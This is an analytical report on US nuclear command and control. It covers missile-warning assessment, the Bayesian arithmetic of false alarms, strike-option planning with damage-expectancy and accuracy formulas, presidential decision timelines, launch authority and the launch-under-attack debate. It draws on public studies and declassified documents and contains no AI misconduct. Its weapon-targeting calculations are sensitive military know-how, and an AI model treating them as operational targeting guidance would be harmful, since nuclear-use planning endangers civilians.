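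Most events go no further than the duty officers. In 1980, the warning system had three levels of conference. Duty officers examined the data in a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report for the Senate Armed Services Committee, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 through June 1980, or almost seven a day. Officers held another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in those 18 months, and no one had ever convened a missile attack conference.

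The military has since renamed the conferences, and no comparable recent counts are public. There can be many more launches now. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift at Buckley and hundreds in a day during some recent wars.

### Who makes the judgment

The NORAD commander assesses only attacks on North America and warns the American and Canadian governments. According to the 2020 handbook, the commander of Strategic Command validates missile warnings for the rest of the world and assesses possible attacks on American and allied satellites. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command also assesses nuclear explosions in space, while regional commanders report on attacks against forces and allies in their areas. This division may have changed since the Pentagon re-established a separate Space Command in 2019.

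The commander's answer has to be short enough to use on an emergency call. DeGering (2015), in *The Role of North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD)*, reproduces a four-word scale from the Joint Chiefs' 2012 procedures for emergency conferences:

- YES means that, in the commander's judgment, a verified attack has occurred, is occurring or is imminent.
- CONCERN means that an attack may be in progress or imminent, and that precautions may be justified while the assessment continues.
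- NO means that no verified attack has occurred or is in progress.
- PENDING means that the commander does not yet have enough information to judge.

These definitions apply to cyberattacks. Those for missiles are not public, but the 2011 instruction refers to missile events and nuclear explosions "assessed as YES," which suggests that missile warnings use the same scale. Some outside accounts instead say that NORAD reports low or high confidence, and that high confidence depends on confirmation by more than one radar. Neither scale has published probabilities, so two commanders could mean different things by CONCERN.

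The scale at least allows for doubt. Hayes criticizes the 2011 instruction for repeatedly requiring "unambiguous" information, which is rarely available in real emergencies. Yet the instruction also states that crews can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never eliminate them.

An assessment also changes as an attack unfolds. Radar data arrive minutes after the first satellite reports, so an early YES might come with a poor estimate of the attack's size. The 2011 instruction requires a separate assessment of every nuclear explosion, even after an earlier YES, and each one could change judgments about the attacker's aims.

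### Confirmation by different physics

Dual phenomenology means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, usually infrared satellites and radar. A large fire might fool an infrared detector, but it would not produce a radar track on a ballistic path. Radar can track a rocket body falling from orbit, but there would be no launch plume for the satellites to detect. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* describes such a case from October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered a falling space object as a submarine-launched missile. Two infrared satellites do not provide dual phenomenology, because both could respond to the same fire.

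Writers disagree about when the second sensor is necessary. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that the American system triggers an alert only after two independent sensor systems detect a threat. That cannot apply to every stage, because radar cannot detect an ICBM until minutes after the satellites do, and in Hart and Goldwater's account satellite detections alone were enough to start a display conference. The 2020 handbook says only that two sources give an assessment the highest possible credibility. It is not public whether the NORAD commander must wait for radar before answering YES.

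The method also does not help when both sensors correctly detect a missile but its purpose is unclear. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. American officers convened a threat assessment conference because one missile had an unusual predicted impact area. RAND, an American research organization, says that ICBMs converted to carry conventional warheads could also set off both kinds of sensor.

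Using two sensors does not protect against a fault in equipment that handles the data from both. In November 1979 simulated attack data entered NORAD's live computer system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts into messages from NORAD to other command posts. Sending the data by a separate route as well helps guard against such faults. In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent their data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD, so officers could compare the two versions. The Arctic radars sent theirs only to NORAD, so the other posts could not make that comparison for half of the evidence for an ICBM attack.

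### How much two alarms prove

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the sensors being independent. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, that each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and that neither sensor ever misses a real attack. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

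P(attack | alarm) = p / (p + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the chance of an attack before any alarm, known as the prior, and f is the chance of getting the same alarm, or pair of alarms, on a day without an attack.

For one sensor, the probability of a false alarm on a given day, f, is one in a thousand. Over a million days, the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and one true one, so the probability that a given alarm signals a real attack is about 0.1 percent. If two sensors fail independently, both give a false alarm on the same day once in a million days. There would be one false pair of alarms for each true pair, so the probability of an attack after two alarms would be 50 percent.

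If 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from a fault that affects both sensors at once, that fault would cause ten pairs of false alarms over a million days, and chance would add about one more. With 11 false pairs for every true one, the probability of an attack after two alarms falls to about 8 percent.

In practice, officers would also check whether the two alarms agreed in time and place, which would rule out most pairs of false alarms that coincided by chance. But reports corrupted by a common fault might agree perfectly. Even without any chance pairs, the ten shared faults would keep the probability of a real attack at about 9 percent. A third sensor that sent its data through the same faulty equipment would not raise that probability.

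During a crisis, the same alarm from the same sensors implies a higher probability of attack. If events raise the prior probability of an attack to one in a thousand, a single alarm implies about the same probability as two independent alarms would on a quiet day.

| Evidence | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 50% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.9% |
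| Two alarms, with 1% of false alarms shared | 8% | 99% |

The prior probability of an attack has to come from intelligence and political judgment, because the sensors cannot supply it. An error in that estimate carries through to the assessment. If officers put the prior at one in a thousand when it should be one in ten thousand, they will take a single alarm to mean a 50 percent chance of attack when the correct figure is 9 percent.

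A crisis may also make false alarms more common. Armies fire more missiles in exercises, crews get tired, and the rules for warning forces abroad let a site commander drop the second release action. If each sensor's false-alarm rate rose tenfold, to one day in a hundred, the probability that an attack was under way would fall from the 99 percent in the table to about 83 percent.

Nobody can measure the daily chance of a nuclear attack, but there are records of false alarms. In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, Marsh (1985) counted six at NORAD from 1978 through 1980, or about one every six months. That count covers a whole headquarters rather than one sensor, but it suggests that the rate in the example is not unreasonably high for the equipment of that period.

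### Why the assessor does not command the strike forces

By 1980 several Air Force commands shared management of the warning system. Strategic Air Command ran the sensors, another command ran the computers and communications links, and NORAD interpreted the data. Hart and Goldwater wanted one commander to manage all the equipment, and Strategic Air Command was an obvious candidate. But they recommended keeping the judgment of whether the country was under attack separate from the responsibility for responding.

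The senators reasoned that both jobs would have to be done at the same time, under extreme pressure, and that each involved different considerations. Nobody they questioned disagreed, but they acknowledged that the matter had received little or no formal study and asked for more.

Another argument for separating assessment from command of the forces is that a commander may have good reason to act on weak evidence. A bomber commander who waits too long may lose the aircraft on the ground, while starting the engines for a false alarm does little harm. But an officer who had just sent crews to their aircraft might find it harder to tell the president that the warning was probably false. A separate assessor has no such decision to defend. The separation also lets Canadian officers help judge an attack on North America without taking part in an American decision to retaliate.

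Separating attack assessment from the command that would retaliate adds a handover when time is short, and the separation might not last through a war. Under the 2011 instruction, Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make one. If an attack destroyed NORAD's headquarters, Strategic Command, which would carry out a retaliatory strike, could also have to tell the president what had happened.

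## How nuclear strike plans are prepared

Planners prepare complete nuclear strike options in advance, and the president chooses among them. A president who learns that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to choose a response, which is too little time to design a strike. For each missile, planners must choose an aim point, a height for the explosion and a launch time. For each bomber, they must also find a route past air defenses and a tanker to refuel it. Blast and debris from one explosion can destroy a second warhead that arrives soon afterward, so changing one target may mean retiming several other strikes.

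Finished options are also easier to order because the crews already have the details and need only a short coded message identifying which option to carry out. A plan drawn up on the spot would have to be sent to them in full, over links that might be failing. However, a president in a hurry can choose only from options that planners prepared, perhaps years earlier and with a different crisis in mind.

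The method dates from the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which took effect in 1961. Until then the Air Force and the Navy had drawn up separate target lists, and both might have struck the same place. A joint staff in Omaha merged the lists into one plan that fixed each weapon's target and timing in advance. The first version was close to a single all-out attack and varied mainly with how long the forces had to prepare. Later presidents wanted smaller options. The military dropped the name in 2003, but planners still match weapons to targets before a crisis and give leaders a set of options.

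### From presidential guidance to a set of options

Planning begins with written guidance from the president on what the nuclear forces should be able to achieve. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's 2020 handbook, the secretary of defense adds more detailed policy, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff then issues instructions to the commands that write the plans.

Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, such as missile silos, bomber bases, submarine ports and command centers. The Defense Intelligence Agency assesses how hard each one would be to destroy. Engineers model the structure to produce a three-part code. According to Hayes, the code consists of a number for hardness, a letter for the kind of pressure that does the damage, and a digit for how much the pressure's duration matters. Larger weapons produce longer blasts, so a building that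 withstands a brief pulse may collapse under the same pressure from a bigger bomb.

In the next step, called weaponeering, planners choose the explosive power, aim point and height of burst that should cause the required damage. One weapon may cover several targets if they are close together. Planners can reduce harm to civilians by using a smaller weapon, moving the aim point away from the center of the target, or exploding the weapon high enough to avoid most of the fallout. Reducing civilian harm can conflict with destroying the target, since a high burst may leave a buried bunker intact.

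Planners assign particular forces only after this. They need to know which weapons are available, how long each takes to get ready and what it would fly over. An ICBM launched from the northern Great Plains at North Korea would cross Russia, where radar crews might mistake it for an attack on Russia, so planners might prefer a submarine in the Pacific. They also set the order of the strikes, for example so that missiles destroy air defenses before bombers arrive. Analysts then check how well each option meets the guidance. Officers would present the finished set of options to the president on the emergency call.

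The plan needs constant updating. US Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994), a partly declassified account of what its planning computers had to do, divides this work by the size of the change. Planners would handle small changes to the target list as routine maintenance, revise the plan after a major change in forces, and write a new one only after a major change in guidance. The production time for a new plan ran from the arrival of the final guidance until the units had data ready to load into their weapons.

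### Options written during a crisis

Preplanned options work best against targets that stay in place. During a crisis, adaptive planning produces new options against mobile forces, newly discovered sites or a country for which no suitable option exists. The 1994 requirements called for this capability anywhere in the world.

The released text omits the time limit for preparing a plan, but it shows that Strategic Command measured the time only until the plan was complete. That measurement excluded the time needed to approve the plan, send it to the forces and do the further planning that falls to individual units. A strike could therefore begin only some time after planners had met the limit.

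Even a fast missile can miss a target that moves during its flight. If a truck carrying a missile drives off at 40 km per hour as an American missile with a 30-minute flight leaves its silo, the truck could be anywhere within 20 km of its starting point when the warhead arrives. That is an area of more than 1,200 square km. Roads and terrain would narrow the search, but planners would still need to know where the truck was going or use a weapon that arrives sooner.

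In practice, advance planning and adaptive planning overlap. The 1994 reforms aimed to save time by keeping a stable core of weapon and target pairings and preparing some missions in advance. A crisis planner could presumably build on both. Strategic Command also wanted common software in its fixed, mobile and airborne command posts so that planning could continue if an attack destroyed the headquarters. Adaptive options would help little in the first minutes of a surprise missile attack. They matter more in a slower crisis, or after a first exchange of strikes, when many assumptions behind the preplanned options may no longer hold.

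### Damage expectancy

Planners mainly measure success by damage expectancy, the probability that an attack will cause at least the required damage to a target. The handbook's formula multiplies four probabilities. The values in this table are invented for illustration.

| Factor | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prelaunch survivability | The weapon survives any enemy strike before launch | 0.90 |
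| Weapon system reliability | The missile or aircraft and the warhead work | 0.90 |
| Probability to penetrate | The weapon gets past enemy defenses | 0.95 |
| Probability of damage | The explosion causes the required damage | 0.90 |

Multiplying the first three factors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95) gives a probability of arrival of about 0.77. Multiplying that by the probability of damage gives a damage expectancy of about 0.69. The weapon would therefore fail about three times in ten, even with at least a 90 percent chance of success at every stage.

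The probability of damage depends on accuracy as well as explosive power. Planners express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the weapons should land. A common textbook approximation assumes that misses follow a bell curve in every direction and that a weapon destroys a target within a radius r but never beyond it. The probability of damage is then

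1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²).

A missile's circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the target within which half its warheads are expected to land. If a warhead's damage radius equals the CEP, the probability of destroying the target is 0.5. If the damage radius is twice the CEP, the probability is about 0.94. Blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of explosive power, so doubling it takes a weapon eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP achieves the same probability with the original warhead, which is why accurate missiles can carry smaller warheads.

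Planners can also aim two weapons at one target, a technique they call layering. If the weapons fail independently, meaning that one weapon's failure does not make the other's more likely, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.693)², or about 0.91.

The assumption that missiles succeed or fail independently is often wrong. Suppose that two missiles aimed at the same target are in the same silo field, and that an enemy attack would destroy either both or neither. They have a 0.9 chance of surviving, and if they survive, each has about a 0.77 chance of working, penetrating and destroying the target. The damage expectancy for the pair is then 0.9 × (1 − (1 − 0.77)²), or about 0.85. Adding more missiles from the same field could never raise it above 0.90. A design fault common to both missiles would have a similar effect. Planners reduce the problem by cross-targeting, which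 assigns different kinds of weapon to the same target, such as an ICBM and a submarine's missile. But both would still miss if intelligence had put the target in the wrong place.

A high damage expectancy for each target can also make the whole attack seem more likely to succeed than it is. With ten targets and a damage expectancy of 0.91 for each, planners should expect to destroy about nine. The chance of destroying all ten is only about 39 percent if the results are independent. That difference would matter to a president considering a strike meant to leave the enemy with no weapons for retaliation.

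### Measuring whether the order gets through

The formula assumes that a crew has received a valid order and acted on it. Strategic Command has the armed services measure that step separately under its instruction SI 526-01 of June 2020, *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting*. The abstract of Hayes's March 2026 analysis mistakenly gives the title of the missile-warning instruction, which Hayes examined separately. Most of SI 526-01 remains classified, according to the release page, Nautilus Institute's *United States Strategic Command Instruction SI 526-01* (2025), which gives the correct title.

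The passages that Hayes quotes define the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message, the coded order to use nuclear weapons, and take every step needed to commit a weapon. The measurement runs from transmission of the message to release of the weapon, including decoding and authenticating the message and unlocking the weapon. It therefore excludes the warning, the president's decision and any delay in reaching the president. Where feasible, a test flight begins with a practice message so that it covers the whole sequence. The services also grade the radio links between airborne launch-control aircraft and missile silos. A connection rate of 99 percent counts as fully satisfactory, and anything below 96 percent as unacceptable.

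The services report the reliability of command procedures to reveal faults and trends, but this figure is not included in weapon system reliability or, therefore, in damage expectancy. In a hypothetical example from Hayes, a missile is 90 percent reliable but its crew has only an 85 percent chance of receiving the order and acting on it, so the combined figure is 76.5 percent. The omission matters even more when several weapons depend on the same message. If a single communications failure would stop both weapons in the earlier example, an 85 percent chance of getting the order through would cut their damage expectancy from 0.91 to 0.77, and adding weapons could not raise it above 0.85.

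Hayes argues that such figures may give commanders, and above all a president, false confidence that a nuclear war would go as planned. Hayes draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who held that no single probability could usefully describe communications under nuclear attack. Links would fail and recover from minute to minute as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere. Peacetime tests cannot reproduce these conditions or show how crews would improvise. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that 27 months without losing contact with the nuclear forces showed how resilient the system was, but no one had attacked it during that time. Hyten also admitted that he could not effectively explain why it worked so well.

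There is still a good case for the practice, because commanders need regular measurements to know whether crews are getting slower or a radio link is getting worse. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) ranks realism second only to safety in missile tests. It calls for equipment representative of the deployed force and, as far as possible, ordinary military crews. The first test launch of each fiscal year must use the airborne launch-control system. Keeping the command figure separate also makes it easier to see whether a problem lies in the missile or in the procedures.

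Hayes's two criticisms are also in tension. If peacetime figures are a poor guide to how communications would work in a nuclear war, multiplying damage expectancy by them would make the result look more complete without making it more accurate. The present figure is clear as long as everyone remembers that it assumes the order has arrived. Leaving out command reliability does little harm when planners compare two missiles controlled through the same links, but it could mislead them when they compare a silo with a submarine, because the order reaches each by a different route.

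Weapon reliability is also uncertain, because test flights are expensive and few. If there were two test flights in a year, a missile with a true reliability of only 0.8 would have a 64 percent chance of passing both. Analysts can combine results from many years, but they must assume that the missiles have not deteriorated over that period. SI 526-01 requires enough testing to detect a specified decline from one year to the next, but the size of that decline and the required level of confidence are secret.

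### What software calculates and what people decide

Strategic Command now plans with the Integrated Strategic Planning and Analysis Network (ISPAN), which grew out of the system described in 1994. *Battle management working to improve nuclear scenario planning* (Welsh, 2014) reports that ISPAN supports both deliberate and crisis planning. Newell's *Battle Management tests USSTRATCOM deterrence software* reports that it consists of 17 applications from five contractors, and that testers can't fully check that they work together without real, classified data. According to *Collaboration Enables Strategic Missions*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, ISPAN generates several courses of action for a given threat and estimates the chance of success, collateral damage, resources and time for each.

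According to the 1994 document, the software helped planners assign weapons, lay out bomber routes and time the strikes so that weapons did not interfere with one another. It also checked physical limits, such as a bomber's range and bank angle or a warhead's re-entry angle. For retargeting, its output had to be compatible with the computers that serve ICBMs and submarines. Crews still needed clear instructions and enough time to update their missiles.

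The same document shows how much planners had to decide. Strategic Command sized the system for about 30 people working on targets, 50 on weapon assignment, 50 on analysis and nine on quality review. It listed many measures of a good plan but gave no formula for combining them, leaving the trade-offs "to planner judgment." A computer could estimate the damage from an option and the number of tankers it needed, but a planner had to decide whether a little more damage was worth the extra risk to the bombers. There is little public evidence of how ISPAN divides this work today, though Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to help re-rank targets as new information arrives.

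Lawyers also review the plans. A memorandum from the late 1990s, summarized in *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026), required legal advisers to examine every operational plan and preplanned target, with no exception for nuclear weapons. According to an undated briefing in the same collection, a proposed site becomes a target only after an operational and legal check. A factory, for instance, must be linked to the enemy's military operations, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage that outweighs the expected harm to civilians. Its value for pressuring the enemy's government does not count.

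*Creeds and Contestation* (Dill and Sagan, 2025) concludes that legal review narrowed the range of industrial targets in US nuclear war plans and gave more weight to collateral damage. The paper traces this large change from the early plans through declassified documents and interviews with nine former officials. It cites a 1963 report to the president that described 533 warheads striking urban industry and government control in the Soviet bloc, destroying an estimated 30 percent of the population and 150 cities. General Robert Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, recalled having a lawyer in the next seat when the command rehearsed its war plans.

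Dill and Sagan also find that American officials interpret the law in unusually permissive ways. For example, the United States treats an enemy's means of political control as a military target, and its estimates of civilian harm leave out many long-term effects. Dill and Sagan would change both practices, and they argue that stricter rules could strengthen deterrence by making American threats more credible. Many of the officials they interviewed feared that stricter rules would weaken deterrence. The target lists are secret, so outsiders cannot check how often these interpretations determine whether a site stays in the plan.

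Preparing options in advance gives lawyers time to examine them, but whether a target is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time of the attack. A barracks may have emptied, or refugees may have gathered beside an air base. An option that was lawful when approved might need another review in the few minutes before the president decides.

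## The decision conference and the president's order

A president would learn of a possible nuclear attack, discuss a response and give any order on a secure conference call. Officers at the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, set up and run the call. It normally starts without the president, because duty officers can dismiss nearly all warnings among themselves.

### Who joins the call

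General Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former deputy director on the Joint Staff, described the sequence to the Federation of American Scientists. Duty officers first bring in people who can help confirm what the sensors have detected, then more senior people. The secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would usually join before the president, and would ask for the president to join if they thought it necessary. If the sensors showed a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the officer in charge of the war room would probably bring in the president at once. War room staff would call the White House Military Office, which would find the president and connect the secure line.

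*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, notes that any senior official, including the president, can also convene a conference at any time. Even a short conference could use up a third of a submarine missile's 15-minute flight. In the March 1980 conference about Soviet missiles from the Kuril Islands, officers took five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

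The false alarm of November 1979 came closer to reaching the president. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of a Soviet missile attack. He was about to telephone President Carter when the warning turned out to be false.

Public documents give only a few current names for these calls. In a 2020 handbook, the U.S. Department of Defense refers to an "emergency communications conference," on which the president, the secretary of defense and the chairman hear the attack assessment. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2021 memorandum by General Mark Milley, then chairman, used the term "decision conference" for the call on which officers authenticate a president's order. Weaver described the decision conference as a separate stage that begins when the president wants to discuss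 nuclear options.

Some advisers might miss the call. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that notification often failed to reach key advisers in time during exercises and real missile launches over the previous decade. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Aides would also be hurrying the president to a bunker, a car or an aircraft, and secure links are least reliable while the president is moving.

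Blair, a former missile launch officer, adds that presidents have been notified several times of ambiguous threats as foreign missile launches have become more common. A commentator in Warrior Maven, who thinks critics exaggerate the danger, writes that nobody who attended nuclear seminars held over nearly 40 years knew of a threat conference in which a president was asked to consider using nuclear weapons. Both accounts could be true, since a president can be told about a launch without being asked to consider a nuclear response.

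### What the president hears

The NORAD commander first gives an assessment and states the level of confidence in it. The head of Strategic Command would then probably brief the president on the options. According to the 2020 handbook, the president hears how likely a nuclear strike is to achieve its objectives and what its diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal consequences might be. The president may also consult allies if the crisis allows. Blair writes that the briefing could shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations, which would be too short to cover most of these points.

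The president can also read the options. A military aide who is always nearby carries a satchel, nicknamed the football, that holds a book of prepared strikes. Blair mentions a single page that shows the main options graphically. The book used to contain dense war plans, but officials simplified it after President Carter complained, and a later aide compared it to a "Denny's breakfast menu." The Federation of American Scientists and Hays write that the satchel also holds communications equipment, but Blair writes that it does not.

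The president does not have to choose any of these options and can order a different strike, wait or do nothing. Planners could prepare a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one that needed hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives.

Chambers and colleagues found that officials had recently rewritten the conference scripts to make the discussion more conversational and "less interrogative." In the most urgent cases, the president in 2019 would still have received the assessment by voice or video, without the kind of visual aids forecasters use to explain a hurricane. The Air Force was developing a tool to help. Cabinet-level advisers had little practice in these decisions, so the most experienced person on the call would probably be a military officer who was there to present strike options.

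Once the president chooses an option, officers in the war room ask the president for a code from a plastic card nicknamed the biscuit. The code takes a few seconds to check and confirms the president's identity, but it does not unlock any weapons. The war room and its alternates hold the separate codes that go into the order to the forces, so someone who stole the card would still have to convince the officers on the call.

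Presidents have lost track of the card. After President Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that contained it, and the FBI later found it in a trash can. President Clinton reportedly mislaid the card for months. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a National Security Agency machine generates the code daily. If both reports are right, nobody was exchanging Clinton's card every day. Officials have not explained publicly how they would identify a president who did not have the card.

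### How many minutes are left

The ICBMs have the tightest deadline, since they must leave their silos before enemy warheads arrive. The table subtracts each step from the incoming missiles' flight time. In the fast cases, the NORAD commander relies on satellite data alone and the president is near a secure phone. In the slow cases, the commander waits for radar and then takes two minutes to judge the evidence.

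| Step (minutes) | ICBM, fast | ICBM, slow | Submarine missile, fast | Submarine missile, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Detecting the launch | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessing the attack | 2 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
| Assembling the call and reaching the president | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Briefing the president | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Confirming the president's identity and sending the order | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
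| Launching the ICBMs | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **Time left to decide** | **21.5** | **5** | **6.5** | **None (4 short)** |

Some of these figures are published estimates. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that radar detects an ICBM about ten minutes after launch, that transmitting the order takes one minute and that the launch itself takes two. Blair allows a couple of minutes for transmission and less than five from the president's order to the launch of the whole ICBM force. The 30-second briefing also comes from Blair. The times for assembling the call, the longer briefing and radar confirmation of a submarine-launched missile at minute four are assumptions.

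In the slow ICBM case, the commander gives an assessment at minute 12, the president joins at minute 17 and the briefing ends at minute 20. The president must give the order by minute 25. In the fast submarine case, the president has heard the options after five and a half minutes and must choose by minute 12. In the slow submarine case, the president must give the order by minute 10 but does not join the call until minute 11. If the submarine were close enough for a ten-minute flight, even the fast case would leave the president only a minute and a half to choose.

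Waiting for radar accounts for more than half of the difference between the two ICBM cases. Because flight time limits the total time available, waiting for better evidence leaves the president less time to consider it.

Published estimates fall toward the lower end of this range. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who allow less than ten minutes, including time to absorb the information and review the options. With the briefing included, the slow ICBM case allows eight. Blair writes that a president might have six minutes or less to deliberate in some cases. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives the lowest estimate, two to three minutes at best. The slow ICBM case would come close to that if it also allowed a minute or two for the missiles to fly clear of their silos.

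The submarine cases assume that the incoming missiles are aimed at the silos. If they were aimed at Washington, the order would only have to leave the war room before impact, and the president would have eight and a half minutes to decide in the fast case. Missiles on American submarines take longer to launch than ICBMs, about 12 minutes according to Lewis and about 15 according to Blair. That does not reduce the president's decision time, because submarines at sea can fire after the attack.

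### A worked first-strike scenario

Hays imagines a crisis in Europe after months of cyberattacks. Diplomacy between Russia and NATO has collapsed, Russia has dispersed its mobile missiles, and intruders are trying to disrupt NATO's military communications. Satellites detect ambiguous heat signatures and a radar in Alaska picks up unusual reflections, but no missile has been launched. Staff in the war room and the White House bunker begin preparing to advise the president. If missiles are then launched, Hays puts the warning time for an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes.

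Such a crisis would change how long the president has to decide. Advisers would probably be near secure phones, so assembling the call might take two minutes, but fear of cyber interference could make the NORAD commander insist on radar confirmation. Using the slow figures for every step except assembling the call, the president would have eight minutes to decide in an ICBM attack. In a submarine attack, the process would still take a minute longer than the time available. More submarines might already be at sea, so less would be lost by waiting, but everyone on the call would also be more likely to believe a false alarm.

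Hays's sources support the general sequence better than some of its details. According to Hays, the president and the secretary of defense hold legal authority over nuclear use together, but according to two of these sources, the Congressional Research Service and the 2020 handbook, the president holds it alone. Hays also describes threat, missile attack and execution conferences, citing a 1979 memorandum about that year's false alarm, which is too old to show what the calls are named today. The early heat signatures are puzzling too, since a missile has no plume before ignition. Hays also uses "launch under attack" for a launch after the first warheads have exploded, whereas the time budget is based on a launch before they land.

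### Who may give the order, and who may refuse it

The National Security Council adopted the president's sole authority to order nuclear use as written policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in a 2024 report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service describes the authority as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president does not need the agreement of Congress or anyone else.

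The secretary of defense may give advice but does not confirm the order, contrary to a widespread belief. Milley placed the chairman in the "chain of communication" but outside the chain of command. During a decision conference, the chairman would help authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed" about its implications.

Officers must obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, including any order for a strike that would violate the law of armed conflict. The Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about legality would more often lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

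This safeguard is strongest when the president starts the conversation and no missiles are in flight. War room staff could then take time to bring in advisers and ask why the president wanted a strike. Kehler would first have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. If the answer was no, Kehler thought an officer should tell the president that the military needed more information, rather than begin by refusing.

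Blair doubts that this would stop a determined president. The war room can send an order directly to the launch crews, and a cancellation from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late. The generals who have spoken publicly about refusing orders meant illegal orders, not merely disastrous ones, and they did not clearly explain what would make a strike illegal. Military lawyers have also approved the prepared options for use in certain circumstances. An officer who objected to one would probably have to argue, perhaps within minutes, that those circumstances did not apply.

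Officials have sometimes tried to add an informal check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers to seek approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if President Nixon gave a launch order. In the last days of President Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers in the nuclear chain to call him if an order came. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to veto a president's order.

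A formal check would require new rules. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, for first use, the secretary of defense should confirm that the president gave the order, and the attorney general should certify that it was legal. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2025 to restrict first use. Blair thinks it is debatable whether Congress can dictate the chain of command within the executive branch.

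### If the president is dead or unreachable

If the president dies, the vice president takes over. Next, the Presidential Succession Act names the speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and then cabinet members in a fixed order. Chambers and colleagues point out that the law therefore always provides a legitimate person to give a launch order. But finding that person might be difficult after a strike on Washington, because officers would have to work out who had survived, reach the most senior survivor and confirm that person's identity. They might also learn later that someone higher on the list was alive.

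A president who is alive but out of contact remains president, and the loss of contact does not transfer authority to anyone else. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but they would have to reach one another to do so.

Predelegation once offered a way around this problem. According to Blair, presidents from Dwight Eisenhower to Ronald Reagan gave military commanders extensive authority to use nuclear weapons. The government cut back this authority at the end of the Cold War because it could compromise civilian control. Chambers and colleagues write that a president can still delegate the authority in theory, but that strict positive control requires the president to authorize a specific strike.

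No public document shows whether any predelegation is in force today. Hays finds no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like Britain's letters of last resort, in which the prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if all communications fail. The secrecy may help deter an attack, since an enemy planning to kill the president and every successor could not be sure that this would prevent retaliation.

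### The dispute over pressure to launch

Critics of the procedure argue that it pushes presidents to launch before enemy warheads land. Everyone below the president would be working through checklists against a deadline and expecting an order to retaliate, which Blair (2007) called "going to war by checklist." In a later article, Blair called the pressure on the president "jamming" and reported that exercises still featured it, even though President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launching on warning. He also quoted General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that in practice planners built a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack."

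Chambers and colleagues dispute that warning leads straight to launch. In their account, advisers can go back and forth between assessing the situation and considering options, and the president can decline to act. Several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack. If an enemy attacked only some of the silos, hundreds of ICBMs would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. Officers have also recognized every past false missile warning as false before it required a presidential decision. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, likewise writes that nothing requires a president to launch on warning, and that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on doing so.

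These replies show that a president is free to wait, which Blair does not deny. Blair worries about how a frightened president would use that freedom with a commander asking for a decision, and there is little public evidence on this. Butler was describing a system built during the Cold War. Outsiders can't check Blair's account of later exercises, and Chambers and colleagues drew on 33 unattributed interviews with experts. They found that the scripts had become less interrogative, which suggests that the older ones pressed the president for an answer and that the pressure had eased by 2019.

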